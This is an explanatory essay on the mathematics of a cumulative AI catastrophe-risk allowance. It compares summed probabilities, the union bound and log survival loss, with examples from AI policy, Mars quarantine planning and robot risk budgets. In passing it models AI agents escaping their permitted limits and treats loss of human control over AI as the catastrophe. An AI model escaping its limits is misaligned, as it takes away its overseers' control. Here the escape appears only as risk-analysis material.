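# What a cumulative AI risk allowance measures: summed probabilities, log survival or integrated hazard

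## Why yearly risks do not simply add up

A cumulative risk allowance is a limit on the total probability of an AI catastrophe over a long period of development, counting every model and every company that builds them. An authority sets the limit, for example 40 percent over ten years. Each risky step, such as training a stronger model or keeping one in service for another month, uses up part of the allowance, and the risky steps must stop when none is left. The catastrophe can happen only once. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) takes it to be an irreversible loss of human control over AI, while other writers mean human extinction.

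Some researchers already state AI risk as a total over several years. Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. An allowance would use this kind of number as a limit instead of a forecast.

No law or company policy now in force appears to do this for AI. Twelve companies published safety frameworks after the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). But developers usually decide what is acceptable with capability thresholds, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. Extra safeguards apply when a model reaches a certain level of performance, without anyone having to estimate the probability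 of harm. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) criticizes the big developers' frameworks for sometimes lacking quantitative thresholds, and urges Anthropic to adopt quantitative thresholds that track risk.

Governments have not gone further. The accord that President Trump and six AI firms signed in September 2026 is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The US Congress has passed none of the three serious frontier AI bills before it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes their tools as evaluations, licensing and powers to block a dangerous model; the strictest bill would also let a federal body limit how fast capabilities grow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), lists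 five principles for such legislation, which include speed limits but not a running total of risk.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* makes the suggestion closest to a cumulative allowance, giving the example of a cap of 1 percent existential risk per company per month. This is a rate ceiling, which limits the risk in each period but keeps no running total. Older industries use rate ceilings too. Ziosi and colleagues cite US aviation, where the probability of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour, and UK nuclear power, where a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Under a rate ceiling, the total risk can grow for as long as the activity continues. Ziosi and colleagues also warn that if developers compare each new model only with an earlier one or a competitor's, risk across the whole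 industry could rise step by step undetected. A running total would show this rise, if someone can work out how to keep one.

### From yearly risk to total risk

A risk of 5 percent a year usually does not add up to 50 percent over ten years. Explaining why requires two definitions. The period risk, p, is the probability of catastrophe in a period, given that none has happened before it. The survival probability, S, is the probability that no catastrophe has happened by a given date.

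At the start S is 1. The world gets through the first year with probability 1 − p₁. To get through two years it has to get through the first and then, from there, get through the second, so the two probabilities multiply. Carrying on to year n:

Sₙ = (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

total risk = 1 − Sₙ

For ten years at 5 percent, S is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or 0.599, and the total risk is 40.1 percent.

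Adding a 5 percent risk for each of ten years gives 50 percent, which is about ten points too high because each year's risk applies only if catastrophe has not already happened. Out of 10,000 possible histories of the decade, catastrophe ends 500 in the first year and leaves 9,500. The second year's 5 percent applies only to those 9,500, so it ends 475. By the start of the tenth year about 6,302 histories remain, and 5 percent of them is about 315. The simple sum counts 500 endings every year, including some in histories that were already over.

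The shrinking numbers (500, 475, and eventually 315) correspond to the ex ante risk, which is the probability, judged at the start, that catastrophe happens in a given period. It equals the probability of reaching that period multiplied by that period's risk.

| Year | Chance of reaching it | Period risk | Ex ante risk | Total risk by year's end | Sum of period risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5% | 5.00% | 5.0% | 5% |
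| 2 | 95.0% | 5% | 4.75% | 9.8% | 10% |
| 5 | 81.5% | 5% | 4.07% | 22.6% | 25% |
| 10 | 63.0% | 5% | 3.15% | 40.1% | 50% |
| 20 | 37.7% | 5% | 1.89% | 64.2% | 100% |

Ex ante risks add up exactly. The ex ante risk of year t is Sₜ₋₁ × pₜ, which equals Sₜ₋₁ − Sₜ, the amount by which the survival probability falls during that year. Summing these falls over ten years cancels the middle terms and leaves 1 − S₁₀. Whether yearly risks add up therefore depends on whether they are ex ante or conditional on surviving to the start of each year.

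It is tempting to think that multiplying requires the years to be independent, like separate throws of a die. It does not. The product is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact whenever each p is conditional on survival up to that point, however strongly the years depend on one another. A pack of cards makes this concrete. Lay out twenty cards face down, one of them marked, and turn over one a year; the marked card is the catastrophe. If the player puts each card back and reshuffles, the years are independent, the period risk is always 1 in 20, and ten years carry a total risk of 40.1 percent. Now suppose that the turned cards stay out. The years are no longer independent, because every harmless card makes the next draw more dangerous. The period risk climbs from 1 in 20 to 1 in 19 and reaches 1 in 11 in the tenth year. The product still works:

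19/20 × 18/19 × … × 10/11 = 10/20

In this second game, drawing ten of the twenty cards carries a total risk of exactly 50 percent. The ex ante risk is 5 percent in every year, so adding the yearly figures gives the right answer. Compounding them gives 40.1 percent, which understates the risk.

Both games fit the phrase "a 5 percent risk each year", so an assessor who gives a regulator that figure without saying whether it assumes survival so far leaves a difference of ten percentage points in the total risk unresolved. The condition is explicit in the economic models of AI development. Gan defines the hazard rate as the monthly chance of catastrophe given that none has happened yet. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) uses the same condition and computes the probability of catastrophe as one minus the probability of surviving.

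When the probabilities are small, adding yearly risks gives almost the same total as multiplying the yearly chances of survival and subtracting the result from one. Forty years at the UK nuclear limit of one in 10,000 a year come to 0.4 percent by addition and 0.3992 percent by multiplication. For many periods of equal risk, the gap is roughly half the square of the sum, as long as the sum is small, so an industry whose risks are in parts per million can safely add them. The gap already matters slightly for a total of 10 percent over a decade, the low end of Hubinger's estimate, which if spread evenly means a yearly risk of 1.05 percent rather than 1 percent. At totals of 40 or 50 percent, the gap is too large to ignore.

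### Very long spans

The philosopher David Thorstad used the same mathematics in a dispute about human extinction on a far longer scale. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, separates period risk from cumulative risk, the probability that catastrophe happens at least once during a whole interval. If the period risk is the same number r in each of N periods, then

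cumulative risk = 1 − (1 − r)ᴺ

which is the survival product with every factor equal. A forum version of the argument, by Eevee and Thorstad (2023), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, has "per-unit risk" in place of period risk and dwells on what happens as N grows. For almost any constant r, the term (1 − r)ᴺ shrinks towards zero and the cumulative risk closes in on one. At 5 percent a year, a single century is enough to reach 99.4 percent.

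Thorstad was responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined a billion people living on Earth for another billion years, which makes about 10¹⁶ lives. Bostrom argued that cutting existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point would be worth at least a hundred million of those lives. A billion years is ten million centuries, so a constant risk per century must be below about two in a million for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of surviving them all. (Thorstad prints 1.6 in a million; his formula gives 1.84.) Many of the writers he is answering put the risk for the present century at 15 to 20 percent. From that level, even Bostrom's small cut in cumulative risk requires reducing the risk per century by a factor of roughly 100,000.

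He also objects that people alive now can lower the risk in their own century, and perhaps in the next few, but can hardly lower it a million centuries away. A cumulative figure over a million centuries therefore mostly counts periods that nobody today can influence.

Readers objected to the constant r. Joe Benton, replying to Thorstad's post, proposed a model with ten centuries at 10 percent risk each, followed by a risk of one in a million per century. The general product still applies in this case. Survival falls to about 35 percent over the first ten centuries, and the next ten remove only a thousandth of one percent of what is left. Thorstad told another reader, Dan Keys, that a constant rate may work as a rough average when risk varies little from century to century, but is a bad idea when it varies a lot. He added that anyone who expects the rate to fall needs to argue for it, since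 assigning a probability to a model is not an argument.

An AI allowance, by contrast, covers years or decades, so the people who set it can affect most of the periods it counts, and the complaint about control largely no longer applies. The complaint about presentation still does, because "5 percent a year" and "40 percent in total" describe the same decade and sound quite different. Assuming a constant hazard is no safer here than it was for Benton. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* uses a scenario where three quarters of the hazard falls in the second half of capability development. A regulator who watched the average in that scenario would think the allowance was lasting well until quite late.

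### What each step uses up

Survival probabilities multiply across periods, so an authority that wants a running total of risk must choose among three quantities. The first is a sum of probabilities, in which the authority adds the probability of catastrophe from each period or training run until the total reaches the limit. The second is the log survival loss, the negative natural logarithm of the survival probability, which adds up exactly across periods because the logarithm turns the product into a sum. The third is cumulative hazard, the instantaneous rate of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far, integrated over the time the danger lasts.

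The method used to total the risks affects when work stops. With an allowance of 40 percent and a period risk of 5 percent a year, an authority that adds the period risks would stop work after eight years, when the total risk is 33.7 percent. An authority that uses the survival product would let work continue for almost ten years. The difference of almost two years is a long time in frontier AI development.

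The choice between period risk and ex ante risk also affects how much of its allowance a company uses for a given step. Suppose a training run carries a 5 percent risk whenever it takes place. If the regulator deducts period risk, the run uses five points in any year. If it deducts ex ante risk, the run uses five points in the first year but only 3.15 in the tenth, because at the outset there was a fair chance that the world would not survive that long. A company could then reduce the deduction for a dangerous run by letting its rivals take their risks first, without making the run any safer. A regulator has to set these deductions in advance, for each training run and each month of deployment, so it must fix the unit first.

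## Counting the stock as a sum of probabilities

The simplest way to record a risk allowance is to list a percentage for each risky step and stop work when the percentages add up to the limit. The total overstates the risk, as ten years at 5 percent showed. People who favour adding can accept this because, if every percentage is right, the true risk cannot exceed the sum, however the separate risks depend on one another.

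### The union bound

The guarantee is the union bound, also known as Boole's inequality: the probability of at least one event is never more than the sum of the events' probabilities. The proof is short. Take n risky steps, and let qᵢ be the marginal risk estimate for step i, which is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, without assuming that the other steps have caused none. In each possible history of the world, let X be the number of steps that would cause a catastrophe. X is 0 in a safe history and 1, 2 or more in the others. Now give each history a score of 1 if X is at least 1, and 0 otherwise. The score is never larger than X, so its average over all histories is never larger than the average of X. The average score is the probability of at least one catastrophe. The average of X is the sum of the qᵢ, because averages always add. So

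P(at least one catastrophe) ≤ q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ

The proof doesn't require the failures to be independent. If two companies rely on the same flawed safety technique, both may fail in the same histories. In those histories X is 2 but the score is only 1, so the sum is too high. If no two failures can happen in the same history, X never exceeds 1 and the sum is exact. When N AI agents each have the same probability F of acting outside their permitted limits, the probability that at least one does so lies between F and the smaller of N × F and 1 (Bouke, 2026, *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*).

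Summing period risks, which assume survival so far, also can't understate the total risk. Each period's ex ante risk is no larger than its period risk, and the ex ante risks add up to exactly the total.

Summing probabilities lets an authority's assessors work separately. One team can study a training run in California while another studies a deployment in London, and nobody needs a model of how the two might fail together. *Scenario theory for multi-criteria data-driven decision making* (2026), a paper on decisions that must meet several requirements at once, derives its first bound on joint risk this way. It describes the bound as easy but conservative, then tightens it with a more elaborate joint assessment.

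Multiplying survival chances gives no such protection when the entries are marginal risk estimates. Janson, Schmerling and Pavone (2015), in *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty*, point out that the product treats failures as independent and is not guaranteed to be conservative. In the card game where turned cards are not returned to the deck, compounding the yearly 5 percent gave 40.1 percent, while the sum gave the correct figure of 50 percent.

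The guarantee also holds when plans change. A real authority would decide on next year's training runs only after seeing how this year's went. *CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for AI agents that operate software tools. Suppose the system charges each action at least its expected harm, given everything known at that moment, and the charges never add up to more than the budget. Then the expected harm of the whole task stays within the budget too. If a catastrophe counts as a harm of size 1, its expected harm is its probability. But every charge has to be an upper limit on the true risk, and as Zhang and colleagues note, a well-calibrated best guess doesn't meet that condition.

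Their work also helps show where the overcounting arises. Expected harm adds exactly, whether or not the steps are independent, because an agent can do damage several times in one task. But a catastrophe that ends everything can happen only once, so the sum double-counts any history in which two steps would each have caused it.

### The Mars derivation of 1967

Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory kept an account of this kind almost sixty years ago for Voyager 1973, a planned Mars mission unrelated to the later Voyager probes to the outer planets. Microbes from Earth might spoil the search for Martian life, so the project had to keep the total probability of contaminating Mars during a twenty-year quarantine below a tiny limit, Q.

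Chamberlain (1967), in *The Voyager Planetary Quarantine Model*, starts from the survival product. He assumes n independent ways of breaking the quarantine, with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. The mission avoids the first with probability 1 − p₁, and so on, so the requirement is

(1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ) ≥ 1 − Q

Multiplying out the left side gives 1, minus the sum of the probabilities, plus or minus a long series of cross terms in which two or more of the probabilities multiply each other. Since Q is tiny, every p must be tiny as well, and the cross terms are negligible. Two sources at one in 100,000 each have a cross term of one in ten billion. Chamberlain drops them all and is left with

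p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ ≤ Q

Replacing the product with a sum is safe even if the limit Q is not small, though he presents it as a simplification that depends on the small limit. By the union bound, the mission's total risk stays within Q whenever the individual probabilities add up to no more than Q, whether or not the sources are independent. Because the engineers' limit is small, their sum overstates the total risk only slightly. *FPR* (2018), a paper on robot collisions, replaces the same product with the same sum and calls the result a bound that is tight when the total probability is far below one. With an AI allowance of 40 percent, the bound would still hold, but it would no longer be tight.

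In the rest of the memorandum, Chamberlain divides Q among the launch vehicle and two planetary vehicles, then divides each of those shares again, down to rocket exhaust, leaked propellant and loose hardware. He adds the probabilities of alternative routes to infection, and multiplies probabilities where several things must all go wrong, as when a rocket stage has to hit Mars and also carry a living organism. The branches have both an allocated probability and an estimated one, so a manager can assign shares from the top down while engineers add up their estimates from the bottom up. An AI authority could divide its allowance in the same way, among developers, then models, then individual training runs.

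Two of his bookkeeping rules are worth copying. When two rocket stages separate, he assigns half the debris risk to each. At most levels of the tree, he also sets aside a contingency allocation for routes that nobody has identified, and enters the estimate for them as zero. He admits that the chance that he has overlooked a significant route may be larger than the contingency.

### Risk as something to spend

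Researchers in robot planning went further and began to treat the sum as a resource. A vehicle crossing an uncertain environment has to keep its probability of failure over the whole journey within some limit Δ, but calculating that joint probability directly is usually intractable. In *Probabilistic Planning for Continuous Dynamic Systems under Bounded Risk*, Ono, Williams and Blackmore (2014) instead set a separate limit δᵢ on the probability of violating each constraint, such as staying clear of a wall at a given moment, and require the δᵢ to add up to no more than Δ. The union bound then guarantees that the probability of violating any constraint during the journey is at most Δ.

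The planner can then choose how large each share should be. Ono and colleagues illustrate this with a racing driver who must keep the probability of hitting a wall below 0.1 percent. A driver who keeps the same distance from the wall all the way round wastes some of that risk, because going close to the wall on a straight saves no time. A better driver keeps well clear on the straights and cuts the corner, which gives a faster lap for the same total allowed risk. Ono and colleagues compare this to dividing up a limited resource.

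The best reason to think of an AI allowance as a stock is that it lets the authority compare training runs done at different times. When risks add, a percentage point used on one run is unavailable to any other, so the authority can ask which run is worth more. A rate ceiling doesn't allow that comparison across time, because risk left unused in one month can't be carried into the next.

*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2021) describes a planner for self-driving trucks that works from a risk budget. The budget starts at a fixed amount, ρ₀, and the planner subtracts the risk of each action after it is taken. The amount subtracted includes the risk of an emergency stop, in case no plan fits within the budget at the next step. Designers can let the budget grow by a fixed amount δ per step, so that the total allowed over T steps is ρ₀ + δT. Setting δ to zero gives a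 pure allowance. The paper proves that the probability of a collision never exceeds the total, provided that the truck starts from a position where a plan within the budget exists.

They then tested the planner on a simulated T-junction with a risk budget of 1 percent. Over 1,000 trials it collided 1.0 percent of the time, while a planner that used optimistic forecasts and kept no account of its risk collided 1.5 percent of the time. The close match with the budget is little evidence of how adding would perform at 40 percent, because at 1 percent the overcounting is a few thousandths of a percentage point, far too small to detect in 1,000 trials. They also ran the planner on a real truck, with virtual traffic for safety, and it stayed within its budget.

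Control engineers still work this way. Barbosa and Löfberg (2026), in *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection*, use Boole's inequality to split a joint limit into individual ones, and let the controller adjust the shares as conditions change. Fixed shares are simpler, but they often make the controller more cautious than necessary. *Chance-Constrained Nonlinear Covariance Control via Robust Linearization Remainder Bounds* (2026) divides part of its risk budget evenly over the steps anyway, to keep the calculation manageable.

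The idea has also been applied to AI systems, though only on a small scale. *CENTRY* (Banerjee and Raju, 2026) defines the risk budget of a deployed AI system as the sum of smaller budgets for its datasets, hardware and models, and describes each component as consuming part of the total. Risk here means the expected harm from that one system. Banerjee and Raju call the division among components a working convention, since the components interact and observers may be unable to separate their effects.

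Zhang and colleagues tested a running budget for AI agents in a simulation of 6,000 tasks of twenty actions each, repeated with twenty random seeds. Their method let a seriously harmful action through in 7.0 percent of tasks without a budget and 11.8 percent with one, using the same amount of computation. Once the budget was full, the system had to apply computationally demanding checks to the next actions, which were often harmless late in a task. The simulation assumes how well each check works, so the exact percentages matter less than the mechanism. A few large training runs could fill an AI allowance in the same way and leave no room for years of low-risk use. This problem arises with any first-come, first-served total, whatever unit the authority uses.

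### Two different sums

"Adding up the probabilities" can mean adding period risks or adding ex ante risks. Huang and colleagues illustrate the difference with a racetrack that has two sharp curves. A car that takes them fast has a 10 percent chance of crashing at each curve it reaches. These are the period risks, and they add up to 20 percent. But only 90 percent of cars reach the second curve, so the ex ante risk of crashing there, judged from the start, is 9 percent. The ex ante risks add up to 19 percent, which is the true probability of a crash.

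Bouke's model of AI agents uses the ex ante sum. An agent makes repeated attempts at a task, and each attempt may end in success, a safe stop or an escape from its permitted limits. Bouke calculates the total probability of escape by multiplying the risk at each attempt by the chance that the agent is still running, then adding the results. This total can be much lower than the sum of the period risks. Suppose an agent has ten attempts, each with a 10 percent chance of escape and a 10 percent chance of success. The period risks add up to 100 percent, but the probability of escape is 44.6 percent, partly because the agent will often have finished its work before the later attempts.

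Ex ante risks therefore add up to the right total, but they are a poor measure of how much of the allowance each step should use. The 5 percent training run used less of the allowance the later it took place, although it was no safer. Under Bouke's formula, a late step also uses less if the whole programme might have ended by then for some harmless reason. A company could argue that its 2035 training run should count for less because the company may well have gone out of business by 2034.

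Steps that happen together also cause a problem. If two companies carry out training runs in the same month, each with an independent 5 percent risk, the total risk is 9.75 percent, a quarter point less than the sum of the two. Neither run came second, so their order can't determine which one receives the discount. The authority could split it evenly, as Chamberlain split the debris, but then the charge for one company's run would depend on what its competitor did that month.

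Charging period risks avoids all of this because the charges stay stable, but they add up to the wrong total. An authority that insists on adding probabilities has to choose between period risks and ex ante risks, which give the right total but charges that drift. Since companies need to know their charges in advance, the rest of the case for adding concerns period risks.

### How large the error is

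Chamberlain dropped all the cross terms. Keeping the ones that involve pairs gives a lower limit on the true total:

(sum of all pᵢ) − (sum of pᵢ × pⱼ over all pairs) ≤ true total ≤ (sum of all pᵢ)

The reasoning is close to the proof of the union bound. Independent events with the same probabilities as the period risks have the same survival product. A history with two failures counts twice in the sum, and subtracting its one pair of failures corrects this exactly. A history with three failures contains three pairs, so subtracting them removes too much. The result can therefore be too low but never too high.

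With an allowance of 40 percent and a risk of 1 percent per period, adding the risks permits 40 periods. These form 780 pairs, each with a product of 0.01 percent, so the correction is 7.8 points and the true total is at least 32.2 percent. The survival product gives the exact total, 33.1 percent. Exact counting would permit 50 periods, with a total of 39.5 percent, because a fifty-first would raise the total to 40.1 percent and exceed the allowance.

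| Allowance | Periods permitted by adding | True total after them | Lower limit from pairs | Periods permitted by exact counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 9.56% | 9.55% | 10 |
| 20% | 20 | 18.21% | 18.10% | 22 |
| 40% | 40 | 33.10% | 32.20% | 50 |
| 60% | 60 | 45.28% | 42.30% | 91 |

If each period carries a 1 percent risk, the choice of method does not change when work stops under a 10 percent allowance. Under a 40 percent allowance, summing the probabilities stops work ten periods early, and under a 60 percent allowance it rules out a third of the periods the allowance was meant to permit. For a limit of one in 10,000, the error from summing would be at most one part in 20,000 of the limit, which a mission planner could ignore.

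### Is the unused part a safety margin?

A defender of adding can reply that the 6.9 points left over at 40 percent are a useful margin, because nobody can measure the risk of an AI catastrophe to within a tenth of a percentage point and assessors may well be too optimistic. If the true risk were 1.26 percent per period instead of 1 percent, an authority that stopped after 40 periods would still be within its allowance. Janson and colleagues make the same point about robots, conceding that adding may lead to inefficient routes but noting that it at least errs on the side of safety.

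Nobody chose the size of this margin, and it has no connection with how wrong the assessors might be. Forty steps of 1 percent use up an allowance of 40 points, but the true total is 33.1 percent, which leaves a margin of 6.9 points. With two steps of 20 percent, the true total is 36 percent and the margin is 4 points. A single step of 40 percent leaves no margin, so the protection disappears when everything depends on one estimate, which is when an authority would most want it.

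The slack also depends on how the failures overlap. Ono and colleagues calculate it for N constraints with equal shares of the limit. It is zero if the failures exclude one another, roughly proportional to the square of the limit if they are independent, and (N − 1)/N of the limit if they all happen together. They think the slack is near the low end in most practical problems, since a vehicle that hits one obstacle seldom hits another, and they expect users to set limits below 1 percent. An AI allowance of 40 percent is far above that, and AI systems built with similar methods may well fail together. The authority chose to add the probabilities because it didn't know how the risks were related, and for the same reason it can't know how much slack it has.

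How a planner spreads a fixed risk budget can change the actual risk severalfold. *Bridging Conformal Prediction and Scenario Optimization* (2026) compares three ways of spreading the same total budget over the steps of a simple control problem. The average probability of breaking the true limit was 1.74 percent when the permitted risk rose from step to step, and 0.25 percent when it fell.

The most extreme case comes from dividing an activity into more pieces. Janson and colleagues took a robot's path with a true collision probability of about 1 percent, estimated the probability of collision at each of roughly a hundred points along it, and added the estimates to get about 23 percent. Multiplying the survival chances as if the points were independent gave 20 percent. Neighbouring points mostly share the same collisions, so every extra point counts them again, and with enough points the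 sum passes 100 percent and keeps growing. An existing method that estimates the risk at each point given that the robot passed the previous one safely gave 2 percent. An AI authority that collected marginal risk estimates monthly instead of yearly could use up its allowance many times faster with no change in the danger.

This also affects period risks, but much less. A year at 5 percent risk uses 5 points when entered once and 5.12 points when split into twelve equal monthly entries.

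If an authority wants a safety margin, Chamberlain's contingency lines are a better model. The authority could calculate the total risk exactly and hold back 6.9 of the 40 percentage points for errors and unidentified risks. At 1 percent per period, this would permit 40 periods, the same number as adding the probabilities, but it would rule out a single 40 percent gamble, which adding allows.

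## Counting the stock as the logarithm of survival

An authority that wants the exact total risk has to multiply survival probabilities, which makes for awkward bookkeeping. Taking minus the natural logarithm of both sides of the survival product turns it into a sum:

−ln Sₙ = −ln(1 − p₁) − ln(1 − p₂) − … − ln(1 − pₙ)

The left side is the log survival loss. It starts at zero, when survival is certain, and grows as risks accumulate. Each term on the right is a positive number that depends only on one step's period risk.

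For an allowance A, the authority can therefore start with a stock of −ln(1 − A) and deduct −ln(1 − p) for each step with risk p. When the stock reaches zero, the deductions add up to −ln(1 − A), so the probability of survival is 1 − A and the total risk is exactly A. An allowance of 40 percent gives a starting stock of 0.511. Each year at 5 percent risk uses 0.0513, so the stock lasts 9.96 years.

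*The Team Surviving Orienteers Problem* (Jorgensen, Chen and colleagues, 2016) uses this kind of accounting to plan routes for robots delivering aid in a war zone, where each road carries some chance of losing the robot. Every robot must reach its destination with at least a set probability. The paper gives each road a weight equal to minus the logarithm of its survival probability, and limits each robot's total to minus the logarithm of the required probability. A route stays within this limit exactly when it meets the survival requirement. Because the weights add along a route as distances do, an ordinary shortest-path algorithm finds the safest route.

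In one of their test networks, each safe road has a survival probability of 98 percent and each dangerous road 91 percent, and each robot must survive with a probability of at least 70 percent. A trip over three roads of each kind has a survival probability of 70.9 percent and uses 0.343 of a budget of 0.357 on the log scale. The risks of the six roads add up to 33 percentage points, over the limit of 30, so a planner who summed them would reject a trip that meets the requirement.

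### Charges that do not drift

Under log counting, a training run with a 5 percent period risk uses 0.0513 of the stock whether it comes first or last. A company therefore gains nothing by letting its rivals go first, whereas it would get a smaller deduction by going later if the regulator deducted ex ante risk. If two companies each take an independent 5 percent risk in the same month, each uses 0.0513 of the stock. The two deductions add up to the correct total, so the regulator doesn't have to decide how to divide a reduction between the companies.

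The order of steps can still affect how risky each one is. If the first run produces a more capable model that raises the second run's period risk, the second run uses more of the allowance. But two steps with given period risks use the same total amount whichever comes first.

Apart from a change of scale, no other unit has this property. Suppose f(x) is the charge for a step with survival probability x. Surviving one step with probability x and then another with probability y is the same as surviving a single step with probability xy, so a consistent account needs

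f(xy) = f(x) + f(y)

The only functions that satisfy this equation and rise steadily as survival falls are positive multiples of −ln x. An authority could use logarithms to base 2 or multiply every entry by 100, but any function outside this family would make the charge depend on how people group the steps or on what came before.

### From percentages to log stock

The last column below expresses each stock as the number of times it would allow the survival probability to halve.

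| Allowance | Log stock | Log stock divided by allowance | Halvings of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0010005 | 1.0005 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 0.105 | 1.05 | 0.15 |
| 40% | 0.511 | 1.28 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.693 | 1.39 | 1 |
| 75% | 1.386 | 1.85 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.303 | 2.56 | 3.32 |
| 99% | 4.605 | 4.65 | 6.64 |

For small allowances the log stock almost equals the probability. The series for the logarithm shows why:

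−ln(1 − p) = p + p²/2 + p³/3 + …

At 0.1 percent, the second term is half a millionth, which is negligible. At 40 percent, the second term is 0.08 and the third is 0.021, and with the smaller terms they raise the stock from 0.4 to 0.511.

For the largest allowances in the table, the two units differ widely. Raising the allowance from 90 to 99 percent adds nine percentage points of probability but doubles the log stock, because two successive 90 percent risks produce a 99 percent total. The log stock grows without limit as the allowance approaches 100 percent.

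The log stock of a 75 percent allowance is 2.7 times that of a 40 percent allowance, although 75 is a little less than twice 40. Comparing the percentages therefore understates how much more generous the larger allowance is. At 5 percent a year, it would last 27 years instead of almost ten. Gan makes the same conversion for a worked example from the AI Futures Project, which puts the probability of losing control at 75 percent if development runs at full speed, and gets ln 4, or about 1.386. A 40 percent allowance would cover only 37 percent of that amount.

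### One large gamble or two smaller ones

Suppose a developer with a 40 percent allowance can take its risk in one step or in two equal steps. An authority that adds period risks treats 20 percent twice as equal to 40 percent once. The true totals are 36 percent and 40 percent. In log units, two steps at 20 percent use 0.446 of the 0.511 available, and the balance would cover a further step at 6.25 percent. If the developer wants exactly two equal steps, each can carry a risk r such that

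(1 − r)² = 0.6

which gives r = 22.5 percent.

| Number of equal steps | Risk per step under adding | True total | Risk per step under log counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 20% | 36.0% | 22.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 34.4% | 12.0% |
| 10 | 4% | 33.5% | 5.0% |
| 40 | 1% | 33.1% | 1.27% |

All the plans in the last column carry a total risk of 40 percent, apart from rounding. The two methods agree when the developer takes all the risk in one step, and they differ more as the risk is spread over more steps. Adding therefore permits a cautious programme of many small steps about a fifth less risk per step than the allowance intended, while still permitting the full 40 percent in a single gamble.

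The charge for one more percentage point explains the pattern. If a step's risk rises by a small amount dp, survival through that step falls from 1 − p to 1 − p − dp, a proportional fall of dp/(1 − p). The other steps multiply survival by the same factors as before, so overall survival falls in the same proportion. The marginal charge is therefore

d/dp [−ln(1 − p)] = 1/(1 − p)

This is 1 for a step with almost no risk, 1.05 at 5 percent, 1.25 at 20 percent, 1.67 at 40 percent and 4 at 75 percent. Raising a step's risk from 0 to 1 percent ends one in 100 of the histories that would otherwise survive the step, while raising it from 39 to 40 percent ends one in 61.

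Adding probabilities counts every percentage point equally, so it understates large single gambles relative to risk spread over many steps. One gamble at 40 percent and forty steps at 1 percent each both add up to 40 points. In log units, the gamble counts as 0.511 and the forty steps as 0.402, so the gamble should use 27 percent more of the allowance.

A company could exploit the flat rate. Suppose it plans ten training runs at 2 percent risk each and one at 20 percent. It then offers to reduce the ten runs to 1 percent each if it may raise the large one to 30 percent. The percentages add up to 40 before and after, so an authority that adds them would have no objection. But the total risk rises from 34.6 to 36.7 percent. In log units, the ten improvements free 0.102 and the increase in the large run needs 0.134, so the company would have to reduce risk elsewhere to make up the difference.

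### Spreading a fixed sum

The same curve explains a recent result about AI agents. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studies systems that respond to computer intrusions in stages, for example by classifying network traffic and then identifying the type of attack. The task fails if any stage fails. Li finds that when the sum of the stages' error limits is fixed, the guaranteed probability of getting through every stage is highest if every stage has the same limit.

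The proof uses the fact that ln(1 − x) curves downwards, which means that the average of its values at several points is never more than its value at the average point. For K stages with error limits α₁ to α_K that add up to α,

(1 − α₁) × (1 − α₂) × … × (1 − α_K) ≤ (1 − α/K)ᴷ

with equality only when all the limits are the same. The marginal charge gives the same answer. Moving a point of risk from a step at 30 percent to one at 10 percent saves about 1.43 and costs about 1.11, so the guarantee improves until the steps are level. With 40 points to distribute, guaranteed survival is 60 percent if one step takes them all and 64 percent if two steps share them equally, and it approaches 67 percent as the number of equal steps grows.

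Li's result requires each stage's error limit to hold given that no earlier stage has failed, which the paper calls a survival-conditional guarantee. Ordinary error limits average over all cases and do not provide this. Without it, only the union bound applies, and that bound is the same however the sum is divided. Li also notes that the result maximizes a guaranteed minimum, so an unequal division might do better in practice if some stages are much harder than others.

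Equal division did best of the three strategies that Li tested on real network data, but the experiment is little evidence about the theorem. With two stages and a total error limit of 10 percent, the guaranteed minimum coverage is 90.25 percent if the limit is split equally and 90 percent if one stage gets all of it. Actual coverage averaged 92.7 percent and varied by a couple of percentage points between set-ups, which would hide a difference of a quarter of a point. Li left checking the survival-conditional guarantee to future work.

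For a risk allowance, the result is mostly a reason to distrust a fixed sum of probabilities. An authority that fixes the log stock instead has no safety reason to prefer equal steps, because every way of using up the stock leaves the same survival probability. It can let a developer concentrate risk in one valuable run, provided that it deducts the full charge from the stock.

### The same limit in different units

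Switching an allowance from probability to log loss does not make it stricter or looser. The function −ln x falls whenever x rises, so these three conditions are equivalent:

1 − S ≤ A

S ≥ 1 − A

−ln S ≤ −ln(1 − A)

A cap on the total probability of catastrophe and the matching cap on log loss allow exactly the same plans. If the authority ranks the permitted plans by some benefit, such as medical progress or economic growth, the same plan ranks first under both caps. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* applies the same reasoning to a regulator who wants as little risk as possible. Minimizing the probability of catastrophe leads to the same choice as minimizing its logarithmic counterpart.

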